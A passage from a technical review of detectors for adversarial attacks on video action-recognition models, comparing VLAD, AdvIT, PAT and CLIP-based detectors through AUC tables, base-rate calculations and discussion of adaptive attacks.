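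| Flickering | SlowFast | 0.12 | 0.267 | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.878 |
| Flickering | MViT | 0.39 | 0.341 | 0.651 | 0.265 | 0.870 |
| Flickering | X3D | 0.37 | 0.540 | 0.596 | 0.455 | 0.906 |
| **Mean of all 16 cases** | | | 0.552 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.911 |

With about 1,550 videos of each kind, chance accounts for a difference of only about 0.01 in an AUC near 0.9, so VLAD-2's lead over shuffling and AdvIT is real for this combination of attacks and recognisers.

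On MViT, though, shuffling did better than VLAD-2 against three of the four attacks, and their averages are almost the same (0.867 and 0.879). Mumcu and Yilmaz report only two cases in which VLAD lost to an older detector, but they count whichever version of VLAD did better in each case, and an operator has to pick one version in advance. VLAD-2 alone lost to an older detector in four of the 16 cases.

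AdvIT worked well against PGD, with an average AUC of 0.918, but averaged 0.430 against the other three attacks. This adds to Song and colleagues' evidence that AdvIT's success against one sparse attack doesn't extend to other attacks.

### Why some AUCs are below 0.5

Shuffling had an AUC of 0.211 for PGD on SlowFast, so an attacked video scored higher than a clean one in only 21% of pairs. The score did contain information about the attack, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector assumes, because shuffling changed SlowFast's output more on clean videos than on attacked ones. Reversing the rule would raise the AUC to 0.789 in this case but lower it from 0.988 to 0.012 for the same attack on MViT.

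The figure is surprising because Hwang and colleagues found that shuffling raised SlowFast's accuracy under I-FGSM, an attack similar to PGD, from 2.3% to 89.1%. Shuffling should easily detect an attack whose effect it almost entirely removes. The VLAD test may have used a stronger attack or a different shuffling procedure.

VLAD-1 also fell below 0.5 twice, for the flickering attack on MViT and X3D. Mumcu and Yilmaz say VLAD-1 is weak because some attacks leave the recogniser unsure of its wrong label. That can't be the whole reason, because the flickering attack left SlowFast much less sure of its wrong label than MViT (0.12 against 0.39), yet VLAD-1 did far better on SlowFast.

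CLIP's uncertainty may explain more. Suppose CLIP gives the three labels in the archery example probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. On the clean video, a confident recogniser outputs (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which gives a VLAD-1 score of 1.25, even though both models rank "archery" first. A weak attack changes the recogniser's output to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and the score falls to 0.007. The recogniser's probabilities are now as evenly spread as CLIP's, so the attacked video looks cleaner than the original under VLAD-1. VLAD-2 ranks the two videos correctly, but by a small margin, because CLIP's probability for the recogniser's top label falls only from 0.40 to 0.35.

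This also fits the results across attacks. VLAD-2 did better than VLAD-1 in all 12 cases that didn't use PGD. With PGD, VLAD-1 did slightly better on all four models. PGD produced very confident wrong labels, so the recogniser's full probabilities were useful.

### Detection rate, strength and speed

A detector with an AUC of 0.911 can still miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked videos followed normal distributions of equal width, VLAD-2 would detect about 60% of attacked videos at a false positive rate of 5%, and about a third at 1%. These are rough estimates, since the real distributions may have other shapes.

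Mumcu and Yilmaz also varied the strength of PGD and describe VLAD as robust to the change. This is expected for VLAD-2, because its score depends on the recogniser's label and CLIP's output but not directly on the size of the perturbation. VLAD-1 could even detect a stronger attack more easily, because the attack makes the recogniser more confident in the wrong label. This advantage would disappear if the perturbation were large enough to disturb CLIP as well.

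The detector processed 78 to 290 frames a second, depending on the graphics card, so a 32-frame video takes roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. This is slower than the 0.01 seconds Thakur and Li measured for PAT, but the two tests used different hardware.

### Honest mistakes and similar actions

The test set contained no clean videos that the recogniser mislabelled. A recogniser in use regularly makes such mistakes, and VLAD could flag them as attacks because CLIP may give the wrong label a low probability.

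Suppose a recogniser labels 80% of clean videos correctly, and VLAD flags 5% of those. If VLAD flagged the mislabelled clean videos as often as attacked ones, say 60% of the time, its overall false positive rate would be 16% (4% from the correctly labelled videos and 12% from the mislabelled ones). The true figure is probably lower, because recognisers tend to confuse similar actions, and CLIP may give both labels a reasonable probability. Leaving out the mislabelled videos may also make CLIP look more reliable than it is, because the remaining videos are probably easier than average for CLIP too.

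Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the warnings are for. A hospital that wants to know when a fall detector is wrong would welcome a warning about a mistake on unaltered video, but a platform that blocks uploaders for tampering would not.

An attacker can also choose a wrong label that CLIP scores almost as high as the right one. The swimming strokes in Kinetics-400 differ mainly in movement, and VLAD's version of CLIP averages over still frames. If CLIP gives "backstroke" 0.40 and "breaststroke" 0.38, an attack that turns one into the other hardly changes the VLAD-2 score. CLIP's averaged output also couldn't reveal a switch between zooming in and zooming out in Jester. The attacks in the VLAD test only had to produce some wrong label, so the results don't cover attacks that aim for a similar one.

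VLAD would also miss the hidden video that Yi and colleagues used against Open-VCLIP, because CLIP and the recogniser would both receive the hidden frames and give them the same label.

### When the recogniser is also built on CLIP

VLAD only works if the perturbation affects CLIP much less than it affects the recogniser. Mumcu and Yilmaz call their set-up the most challenging case for a detector because the attacker has the recogniser's weights, but the attacker did not use CLIP's weights, which are public. An adaptive attack would combine the gradients of both networks to look for one perturbation that raises the score of the same wrong label in each. CLIP can be fooled on its own, since Kim and Um's attack reduced its accuracy on UCF-101 frames to 0.0%. An experiment would have to measure how much larger a perturbation must be to fool both networks at once.

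If the recogniser is CLIP-based, an attack on it may also fool the CLIP-based detector, even if the attacker doesn't target the detector. In the simplest case, the recogniser is plain CLIP, averaged over the same 32 frames and compared with the same label texts as the detector. Then $p_a$ and $p_c$ are identical, and the VLAD-1 score is zero for every video, attacked or not. VLAD-2 also fails in this case, because the label it checks is always the one that CLIP ranks first.

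Fine-tuning makes the two networks less alike, but perhaps not by enough for VLAD to detect the attack. Suppose an attack on a fine-tuned classifier such as ViFi-CLIP changes its output to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the same perturbation changes public CLIP's output to (0.85, 0.08, 0.07). The VLAD-1 score is 0.01, lower than the 0.04 of the clean video in the first example. Detection therefore depends on how well a perturbation computed on the fine-tuned classifier transfers back to the original encoder. *From Pretrain to Pain* found strong transfer in the other direction, from a public VideoMAE encoder to a detector fine-tuned from it.

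VLAD can use any vision-language model in place of CLIP, so an operator could protect a CLIP-based classifier with an unrelated model. To test whether this helps, one could attack ViFi-CLIP and Open-VCLIP with PGD, then measure VLAD's AUC once with public CLIP and once with the unrelated model.

### Detection with a single shared encoder

Some kinds of detector can work even when they share an encoder with the model under attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked CLIP-style image classifiers and used the same frozen encoder to detect the attacks. Instead of looking for disagreement between two models, their detector compares each image with general text prompts in seven categories, which are separate from the labels that the attacker tries to change.

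The software computes 43 numbers from these similarities. Some describe how the similarities spread over the categories, and others show whether prompts with related meanings get related values. The rest include the distance from the usual pattern of clean images and the change in the encoder's output when the software shifts the image slightly, blurs it or adjusts its contrast. A small network trained on clean and attacked images turns these numbers into a score.

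The table compares the AUCs in the standard test with those in a test where the attacker also optimised against the detector. Both tests used a ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Dataset | Attack | Standard attack | Attack aware of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| STL-10 | CW | 0.982 | 0.814 |
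| STL-10 | Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 |

(CW searches for a small perturbation that changes the label by a chosen margin, and Flow warps the picture instead of changing its colours.)

The standard results are close to perfect, but they come from training a separate detector for each attack. A detector trained only on PGD still had AUCs of 0.90 or more on attacks it was not trained on. Performance fell much further when the attacker knew the detector than when the attack method was new. The two tests in the table also differed in sample sizes and procedure, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

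Four detectors based only on where an image's vector lies relative to clean ones did worse against attacks designed to account for them, with average AUCs between 0.648 and 0.752. *GeoDetect* (2026) develops detectors of this type for vision-language models, on the theory that attacked inputs lie away from the region clean inputs occupy.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a much simpler detector, which uses only the classifier's highest probability. Its AUC ranged from 0.583 to nearly 1, depending on the dataset, encoder and attack. The VLAD comparison would have benefited from such a baseline. Under the flickering attack, CSN's wrong labels had an average probability of 0.06, which an operator might notice without running CLIP.

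### Asking CLIP about noise

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to look for the perturbation itself. Its detector, A4D, works on single images and needs neither the classifier nor its output. It compares the image with ten texts, including "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with adversarial perturbations".

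To calibrate it, one takes 200 clean images from the dataset in question and computes their similarities to the ten texts. The software rescales the similarities for each text to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of the ten that varies most among the clean images. If $\tilde u$ holds a new image's ten rescaled similarities and $v_1$ the weights, the score is

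$$s=\tilde u^{\top}v_1 .$$

With two texts, each weighted 0.7, an image 3 and 2 standard deviations above the clean averages would score 3.5.

The tests used attacks on four image classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the attacks that have one. The table gives the AUCs.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Square | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
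| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.832 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 |

Krakover and colleagues attribute the weaker results on CW and DeepFool to the shape of the perturbations, which follow the edges in the picture and look less like random noise. Their size may also matter, because both attacks search for a change just large enough to fool the recogniser, while the others may use the full budget.

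They describe A4D as zero-shot, and it runs without examples of attacks, but they used such examples to design it. They chose the texts by hand, based on how well each worked on validation images; "An image with noise" worked, but "A noisy image" was useless. They also tested four ways of combining the similarities on attacked images and picked principal component analysis. They based this choice on the DeiT-Small results in the table, so those results aren't an independent test. The runner-up's average was only 0.009 lower, which suggests that the choice added little to the reported accuracy.

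The paper also presents A4D as the first use of CLIP to detect adversarial attacks, but VLAD did this two years earlier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had also already fine-tuned CLIP to detect attacks on images in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025). Mumcu and Yilmaz moved on to road signs in *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection* (2024), which presents a small vision-language model.

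If A4D were applied to each frame of a video, it could identify the altered frame, which VLAD cannot do. It could also detect a pattern repeated in every frame. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames, independently of one another, it would flag at least one frame in 28% of clean 32-frame clips. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the actual figure should be lower, with the false alarms concentrated in certain videos. These are most likely to be grainy or heavily compressed videos, because their frames may match texts about noise and artefacts even without an attack. A4D might miss the flickering attack, which changes the tint of a frame without adding noise.

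A4D processed an image in about 9 milliseconds, or roughly 0.3 seconds for 32 frames. The ten texts are public, so an attacker could add a term to PGD that keeps the image's similarity to those texts low. The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the detector.

### Noisy frames and swapped frames

CLIP, as VLAD uses it, has no information about the order of frames. Newer vision-language models can take a whole sequence of images and answer questions about it, so they could in principle detect frames that are out of order. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) tested this in *What's the Catch?* with the TimeCatch benchmark. In half of the sequences, they either swapped two neighbouring frames or replaced one frame with random noise. They then asked five open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, whether each sequence had been altered. Guessing would therefore give 50% accuracy.

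The sequences had four to eight frames, taken 1 to 1.5 seconds apart in the video datasets. They showed colliding objects in two artificial datasets (CLEVRER and CRAFT), street scenes from a moving car (DriveLM) and competitive diving (MTL-AQA). The best model-dataset combination reached 99.6% on noisy frames but 57.4% on swapped ones. On CLEVRER, the five models detected swaps with 49.2% to 51.9% accuracy.

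People did much better than the models on swapped frames. On 72 sequences from each dataset, people were right 75.0% to 91.7% of the time, while no model passed 70% on the same sequences. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas call human performance near-ceiling, which seems too strong for 75%, but the results do show that the swaps were visible. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model overall, tended to answer "position 2" when asked where the swap was, regardless of the true position. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL detected more swaps, though the gain was smaller than for noisy frames.

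Some models struggled even with frames that contained nothing but noise. On the diving sequences, detection accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 94.1%, and one model located the noisy frame in only 30.9% of CLEVRER sequences. An adversarial frame still shows its original picture, so it should be much harder to find than the noisy frames in TimeCatch.

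## How far can the reported detection rates be trusted?

A detector's reported detection rate is a poor guide to how it will perform on a different attack, classifier or dataset. AdvIT, which compares each frame with a version rebuilt from earlier ones, has an AUC of 0.97 in the paper on PAT and an average AUC of 0.552 in the paper on VLAD. Both figures can be right, because the two tests used the same detector but differed in almost every other way.

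### Why AdvIT has both 97% and 0.552

The 97% that Thakur and Li list is for one sparse attack on the UCF-101 dataset. Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT on a recurrent network because the sparse attack was designed for such networks. The 0.552 in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* is an average over four attacks on three convolutional networks and a transformer, all with the Kinetics-400 dataset.

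| Detector | Published figure | Recogniser | Dataset | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT, as listed by Thakur and Li | AUC 97% | Recurrent network | UCF-101 | Sparse |
| AdvIT, tested by Mumcu and Yilmaz | Mean AUC 0.552 | CSN, SlowFast, MViT, X3D | Kinetics-400 | PGD, FGSM, one-frame, flickering |
| AdvIT, tested by Song and colleagues | About 15% detected, 3% to 4% false alarms | C3D, I3D | UCF-101, HMDB-51 | StyleFool, U3D, Geo-Trap |
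| Exception index of Jia and colleagues | F1 score 77% | Recurrent network, C3D | UCF-101 | Sparse, dense |
| PAT | AUC 97.6% (sparse), 94.1% (dense) | Recurrent network | UCF-101 | Sparse, dense |
| VLAD-2 | Mean AUC 0.911 | CSN, SlowFast, MViT, X3D | Kinetics-400 | PGD, FGSM, one-frame, flickering |

AdvIT did worse than VLAD-2 in 14 of the 16 cases where both were tested on the same videos, even though its highest AUC in the table is above VLAD-2's. PAT has the highest AUC of the three, but no one seems to have tested PAT and VLAD on the same videos, so nobody knows which is better.

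AdvIT can look good or useless depending on which attacks a paper tests. In the VLAD test, its average AUC was 0.918 for PGD, 0.493 for the one-frame attack, 0.448 for FGSM and 0.350 for flickering.

Detection rates also depend on attack strength, though not always in the same direction. AdvIT did worse against weaker attacks when Mumcu and Yilmaz varied the budget of PGD, but worse against stronger ones in the object detection tests by Xiao and colleagues. The detector based on shuffling had an AUC of 0.211 for PGD on SlowFast at the standard budget of 0.03, and 0.06 when the budget rose to 0.1.

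Even VLAD's own figures differ between tests. To choose a formula for the score, Mumcu and Yilmaz used 500 Kinetics-400 videos from ten classes and attacked MViT with PGD and FGSM. VLAD-2 had an average AUC of 0.99. In the main test, which covered all 400 classes, its average for the same attacks on MViT was 0.886. Ten actions are easier to tell apart than 400, which probably explains most of the difference.

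### What the percentages measure

The 77% that Thakur and Li list as an AUC for the exception index is most likely an F1 score. Jia and colleagues plot an ROC curve but don't give an AUC value, and their best F1 score, at the threshold they chose, is exactly 77%. They measured it on a mixture of sparse and dense attacks, and Thakur and Li list the 77% in the column for that mixture.

One can estimate the real AUC from the published precision and recall. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, the eight thresholds give eight points on the ROC curve. Joining them with straight lines gives an area of about 0.74, and the true curve may lie somewhat higher. An AUC of 77% is therefore possible, and Thakur and Li could have measured it from the plotted curve. But it seems more likely that the F1 score was mistakenly reported as the AUC than that the two values happened to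 match.

The distinction matters because F1 depends on the proportion of test videos that are attacked. Jia and colleagues describe a mixture of two attacked videos for every clean one. On that mixture, a detector that flags every video has an F1 score of 80% and an AUC of 0.5. Thakur and Li subtract the 77% from PAT's AUC and report an improvement of about 17%, but this difference has no clear meaning if one figure is an AUC and the other an F1 score.

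PAT's own detection rates may not be true positive rates either. Thakur and Li define a detection rate as the share of frames or videos that the network correctly classifies as clean or attacked, which is accuracy. With equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, the 92.86% for the sparse attack could mean that PAT caught every attacked video and flagged 14% of the clean ones, or that it caught 88% and flagged about 2%. Thakur and Li call frame detection rates of 51% and 52% almost equal to a random guess, which fits accuracy on a balanced set better than a true positive rate.

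(Their formula for videos can't be what they computed. It multiplies the decisions for all frames, so a video would count as attacked only if the network flagged every frame, and with 40 frames that would almost never happen.)

Papers also differ in which videos they count as attacked. Mumcu and Yilmaz included only attacks that changed the label. Jia and colleagues set their threshold using attacked versions of 500 randomly chosen videos, and don't mention removing attacks that failed to change the label. In a separate test, C3D's accuracy was 89% on clean videos and 59% under the dense attack, so about two thirds of the correct labels stayed correct. If the threshold test was similar, many of the attacks that the detector missed had not changed the label.

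### One attack in a thousand videos

Test sets usually contain at least as many attacked videos as clean ones, but a video platform may receive very few attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one upload in 1,000 is attacked and that a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate. Nobody has published how often such attacks occur.

Out of 100,000 uploads, 100 are attacked and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags 90 attacked videos and 4,995 clean ones, so only 1.8% of the flagged videos are attacked. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of uploads that are attacked, $d$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged videos that are attacked is

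$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, about 95% of the videos flagged by the same detector would actually be attacked.

Raising the detection rate would hardly increase the share of flagged videos that had actually been attacked. Even if the detector caught every attack, that share would be only 2%. To get it to about half, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 clean videos.

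A detector's AUC is a poor guide to how many attacks it catches at a false positive rate as low as 0.1%. If the scores of clean and attacked videos followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with VLAD-2's average AUC of 0.911 would catch only about 12% of attacks at that rate. With PAT's AUC of 0.976, it would catch about 38%. These estimates depend on the extreme ends of the distributions, where the assumption is least reliable.

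The published tests are also too small to measure false positive rates in this range. The VLAD test had about 1,550 clean videos for each recogniser, so a rate of 0.1% would mean one or two false alarms. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.19% at the 95% confidence level.

A false positive rate measured on one kind of video may not hold for another. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated video on political footage. With thresholds set on a general video benchmark to flag 5% of real videos, the detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political clips. In the example above, an increase of that size would lower the share of flagged videos that are attacked from 1.8% to between 0.6% and 0.8%.

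One alternative is to test many inputs together. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping a queue of recent inputs and comparing it as a group with a clean reference set, which is how USAD works. They tested groups in which as few as 20% of the images were attacked. If only one input in 1,000 is attacked, a group of 100 usually contains no attacked inputs and almost never more than one. The method is therefore better suited to detecting an attacker who sends many altered inputs in a short time, such as someone running a query-based attack, than one who uploads a single video.

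Within a single video, 20% is a more realistic share of altered frames. The sparse attack in the PAT test altered nine of 40 frames, or 22.5%. The one-frame attack altered one of 32, or about 3%, far below the share Zhou and colleagues tested.

### From flagged frames to flagged videos

A low error rate per frame can still produce many false alarms per video. Under PAT's rule of three flagged frames, if the network wrongly flags each clean frame with probability $q$, independently of the others, the false positive rate for videos of 40 frames is

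$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{40}{k}q^k(1-q)^{40-k}.$$

With $q$ at 10%, the rule flags about 78% of clean videos. With $q$ at 2%, it flags about 5%. Flagging only 0.1% of clean videos would require a per-frame error rate $q$ of about 0.5%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of PAT.

Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and some videos are noisier than others. If the 10% of wrongly flagged frames all came from the same 10% of videos, the false positive rate for videos would be 10% instead of 78%. But dependence can also raise the rate. A per-frame rate of 2% means an average of 0.8 wrongly flagged frames per video. If these errors always came in groups of exactly three, the false positive rate for videos would be 27%, compared with 5% for independent errors. Readers can therefore infer very little about the false positive rate for videos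 from a paper that reports only a per-frame rate.

Requiring three flagged frames also makes attacks on a single frame hard to catch. Suppose a detector judges each frame separately, flags 83% of altered frames and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If only one of the 40 frames is altered, then even when the detector catches it, at least two clean frames must also be wrongly flagged to reach three. With independent errors, the detector would flag about 16% of these videos, compared with 5% of clean ones. PAT should do better, since an altered frame also changes the transition frames on either side.

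### Attackers who know the detector

AdvIT is the only video detector in the table whose designers report testing it against an attacker who knew about it. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the classifier, the flow estimator and the detection method, but couldn't predict the random noise that AdvIT adds to the flow. The attacker averaged over 30 samples of this noise to look for a perturbation that would give the same wrong output on the real frame and the rebuilt ones. According to the paper's abstract, the detection rate stayed "almost the same". Perturbations computed for one flow estimator rarely worked on another.

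This was a serious test for 2019, because the attacker had a lot of information and accounted for the randomness, which many evaluations neglect. But the attacker could optimise only the current frame, so they could influence the movement in the rebuilt frame but not its colours. Someone who uploads a whole video can alter all its frames together and so control the colours too. The attack losses that Xiao and colleagues name when describing this test also come from work on tasks such as segmentation, where the model gives an output for each frame, whereas an action recogniser gives one label for the clip.

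By later standards, the test is too narrow to show that AdvIT withstands a knowledgeable attacker in action recognition. This limitation may not matter much in practice, since three of the four attacks in the VLAD test reduced AdvIT to chance level or below even though they weren't designed to evade it.

Dependence on optical flow is another possible weakness. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, 2024) describes several attacks that corrupt the estimated flow, including some on action recognisers that take flow as input. The paper also gives advice on evaluating defences for optical flow, because earlier proposals contained avoidable mistakes.

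Cakiroglu and colleagues show that a detector can look robust because the attack used to test it was unsuitable. Compressed videos store a motion vector for each block of pixels, which records where the most similar block in the previous frame lies. Some detectors of AI-generated video use these vectors. Gradients don't pass through the compression software, so an ordinary gradient attack gets little information about how to change them. When Cakiroglu and colleagues searched for perturbations by running the actual software, small ones changed many of the vectors. The best and second-best matches for a block typically differed by only 0.15 to 0.34 grey levels, so changing each pixel by one level could make the second-best match the best. They could guarantee that the vector would stay the same for only 5% to 11% of blocks.

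The other video detectors have had less demanding tests. Thakur and Li report no test in which the attacker knew about PAT. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) criticises Jia and colleagues for testing only black-box attacks. "Black-box" here presumably means that the attacker knew nothing about the detector or the repairs, since Jia and colleagues' sparse attack uses the classifier's gradients. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that an attack that also fools the vision-language model could defeat VLAD, but they leave such attacks to future work.

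Work on still images suggests that this omission could matter. Zhou and colleagues note that one image detector based on diffusion models was vulnerable to attacks designed for it. They report that USAD withstood their own adaptive attack.

Attackers may not need to know how the detector works. If it misses 10% of attacked videos, and someone uploads ten differently altered versions of the same clip, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%, assuming the misses are independent. The detection rate per video therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying, unless the operator also reacts to repeated attempts.

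An attacker can also target the detector by altering a harmless video so that it gets flagged, for example to have another person's footage blocked. Cakiroglu and colleagues call this framing. Changes of only one grey level made four published detectors of AI-generated video flag nearly every real clip. The tests of PAT and VLAD cover only attackers who want to change the recogniser's label.

### Shuffling and smoothing in VCR-Bench

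VCR-Bench tests defences that alter a video before classification. The two that work on frame order or timing gave little or no protection against I-FGSM. Plinskiy and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 5.2% without a defence, 5.3% with temporal shuffling and 3.8% with a temporal median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its values in nearby frames. The table compares I-FGSM with the benchmark's Korhonen attack. All figures are percentages averaged over the models. The last column is an estimate calculated from the results for StAdv, another attack in the same test.

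| Defence | I-FGSM: robust accuracy | I-FGSM: attack success | Korhonen: robust accuracy | Korhonen: attack success | Estimated accuracy on clean videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 93.0 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 74 |
| Shuffling | 5.3 | 92.8 | 24.9 | 66.3 | 74 |
| Temporal median | 3.8 | 94.6 | 8.7 | 87.8 | 70 |
| Flip | 5.5 | 92.6 | 10.9 | 85.2 | 74 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 92.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 68 |
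| Crop and resize | 9.2 | 87.5 | 56.0 | 24.5 | 74 |
| Rotation | 14.0 | 79.4 | 58.0 | 16.8 | 69 |

Rotation was the best defence against I-FGSM, yet four in five I-FGSM attacks still succeeded. It stopped most Korhonen attacks. Testing only the Korhonen attack could have made both rotation and cropping look like effective defences.

It's not certain which rows in Plinskiy and colleagues' defence table describe adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks are computed against the classifier with the defence in place, while non-adaptive attacks are computed against the undefended classifier and the defence is added only afterwards. The researchers say they run adaptive attacks wherever they can differentiate or approximate the defence, and mark the other settings as non-adaptive. No row in the table is marked, so all of them should be adaptive, but the researchers may have forgotten the marks.

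The I-FGSM results fit the first explanation. When Hwang and colleagues computed I-FGSM on an undefended I3D, shuffling raised the model's accuracy from 0.3% to 94.1%. In VCR-Bench, shuffling added 0.1 points on average. The benchmark used different models and twice the attack budget, but the gap would be easier to explain if its attack took the shuffling into account. That would also strengthen the suspicion that Hwang and colleagues' adaptive attack was weak, since it did worse than plain I-FGSM.

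These results also matter for detectors that compare a recogniser's output before and after shuffling, because such detectors miss an attack that produces the same wrong label both times. VCR-Bench measured only the label with the defence in place, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Are attacks that preserve agreement harder to detect?

In principle, an attack should be easier to detect by comparing neighbouring frames the less alike it makes those frames. Kim and colleagues' BTC-UAP and the temporal term in *From Pretrain to Pain* reduce the similarity between neighbouring frames, while BMTC makes the gradients of neighbouring frames more alike. There seems to be no published test of AdvIT, PAT or the exception index on any of these three attacks.

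The VLAD test shows that AdvIT can miss an attack that causes a visible break between frames. AdvIT did no better than chance against the one-frame attack, which leaves one altered frame among clean ones, but it did well against PGD, which alters every frame. AdvIT compares the recogniser's outputs for frames rather than their pixels, so it detects an attack only when those outputs change strongly. PGD gave the wrong label an average probability of at least 0.92, while the average for the other three attacks never exceeded 0.73. A perturbation can be very inconsistent over time and still change the output only slightly more than an imperfectly rebuilt clean frame does.

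Pony and colleagues designed the flickering attack assuming that altering only a few frames is a disadvantage, because a sudden change looks unnatural to people and to detectors. The VLAD test fits this assumption: flickering was harder to detect than the one-frame attack, with an average AUC of 0.581 against 0.686 over four detectors. However, flickering also produced the least confident wrong labels on most of the recognisers, so its smoothness may not be why it was harder to detect.

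Other papers measure consistency without measuring detection. *CAVALRY-V* moves the previous frame's perturbation along the optical flow, which the formula writes as $W(\delta_{t-1})$, and compares it with the current one:

$$\mathrm{NFC}=1-\frac{\lVert W(\delta_{t-1})-\delta_t\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2}.$$

The value is 1 if the perturbation follows the motion exactly, and would be about −0.41 for two unrelated patterns of equal size. The attack has a positive value, so its perturbations follow the motion to some extent. *ReToMe-VA* (2024), an attack that alters videos with a diffusion model, ranks first for smooth motion and lack of flicker among the attacks it was compared with. Both results suggest AdvIT would have difficulty detecting these attacks, though a detector could still catch a video that looks smooth.

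The most direct evidence comes from *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026), which studies a different task. It adds perturbations to videos to stop other people from training video generators on them. A version computed with PGD, without regard to time, gave the strongest protection at first but lost most of its effect after any of three filters that smooth a video over time. The protection from a version designed for temporal consistency changed only slightly. Perturbations that vary from frame to frame are therefore easier to remove by smoothing, at least when the person who computed them didn't expect it. This doesn't show that they are also easier to detect, but PAT's transition frames pick up the same variation that smoothing removes.

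Koren (2022), in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, reports that consistent attacks were "less noticeable by detection methods". In that paper, a consistent attack changes the estimated movement of one kind of object and leaves the estimates for the rest of the scene alone. The result supports the general idea that attacks are harder to detect when they disturb less, but it doesn't concern agreement between frames.

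The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* would allow a test of whether reduced agreement between frames changes the detection rate. Its temporal term contributes little to the attack's success, so one could compute perturbations with and without the term on the same clips and compare the detection rates. Any large difference would come from the reduced agreement between frames, not from a stronger attack.

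### No results yet for CLIP-based classifiers

No published study appears to test a temporal detector on a CLIP-based video classifier. VCR-Bench comes closest because it includes both ActionCLIP and temporal shuffling, but it uses shuffling as a defence and its published results are averaged over all models. The benchmark's software already includes the attacks and the classifier, so someone could add AdvIT or PAT and run the test.

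If a detector uses the classifier's output, its results on other networks are a weak guide to how well it will work on CLIP-based models. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* tested whether X-CLIP's similarity scores could separate UCF-101 clips from shuffled copies of themselves. The AUC was 0.499, about chance level, even though the clips came from six classes with a lot of motion. The test measured sensitivity to frame order on clean videos and did not test attack detection, but a detector based on shuffling relies on the classifier being sensitive to frame order in attacked videos.

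False positive rates may differ even between classifiers that share an image encoder. CLIP encodes each frame separately, and Jon and colleagues added a training loss to EV-CLIP to reduce the resulting variation between frames. The loss averages a penalty over all pairs of frames. The penalty is 0.11 for a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 and 0.51 for a pair with a similarity of 0.2, so training mostly brings together the frames that differ most. Clean frames should then agree more often than they do in plain CLIP, and a threshold chosen for one model would be wrong for the other. PAT avoids this problem because it analyses only pixels, so its results are the most likely to carry over to other classifiers, provided the attack leaves similar traces.

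### Robust encoders and test-time defences

Instead of detecting attacks, an operator can try to make the classifier harder to fool. One approach is to replace CLIP's image encoder with one trained on attacked images. Cakiroglu and colleagues used such an encoder in a detector of AI-generated video that averages its frame vectors, as ViFi-CLIP does. The smallest budget that hid a typical generated clip was 5.3 to 8.4 grey levels for detectors built on this encoder, compared with 0.08 for a detector without it. Another approach is to leave CLIP unchanged and correct the input at test time. TTC does this by adding a small perturbation that pushes an image's vector away from its possibly corrupted position. On Caltech101, a dataset of photographs, Kim and Um found that TTC's accuracy fell from 78.8% under a weak attack to 26.3% under a strong one. Their own method, MAC, combines several corrected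 versions of the image and kept 80.6% under the strong attack. But the attack they describe targets CLIP without the defence, so an attacker who also targeted MAC might do much better. None of these results is for action recognition in video. Both approaches could still be useful there, because they don't flag videos as suspicious and so cause no false alarms.
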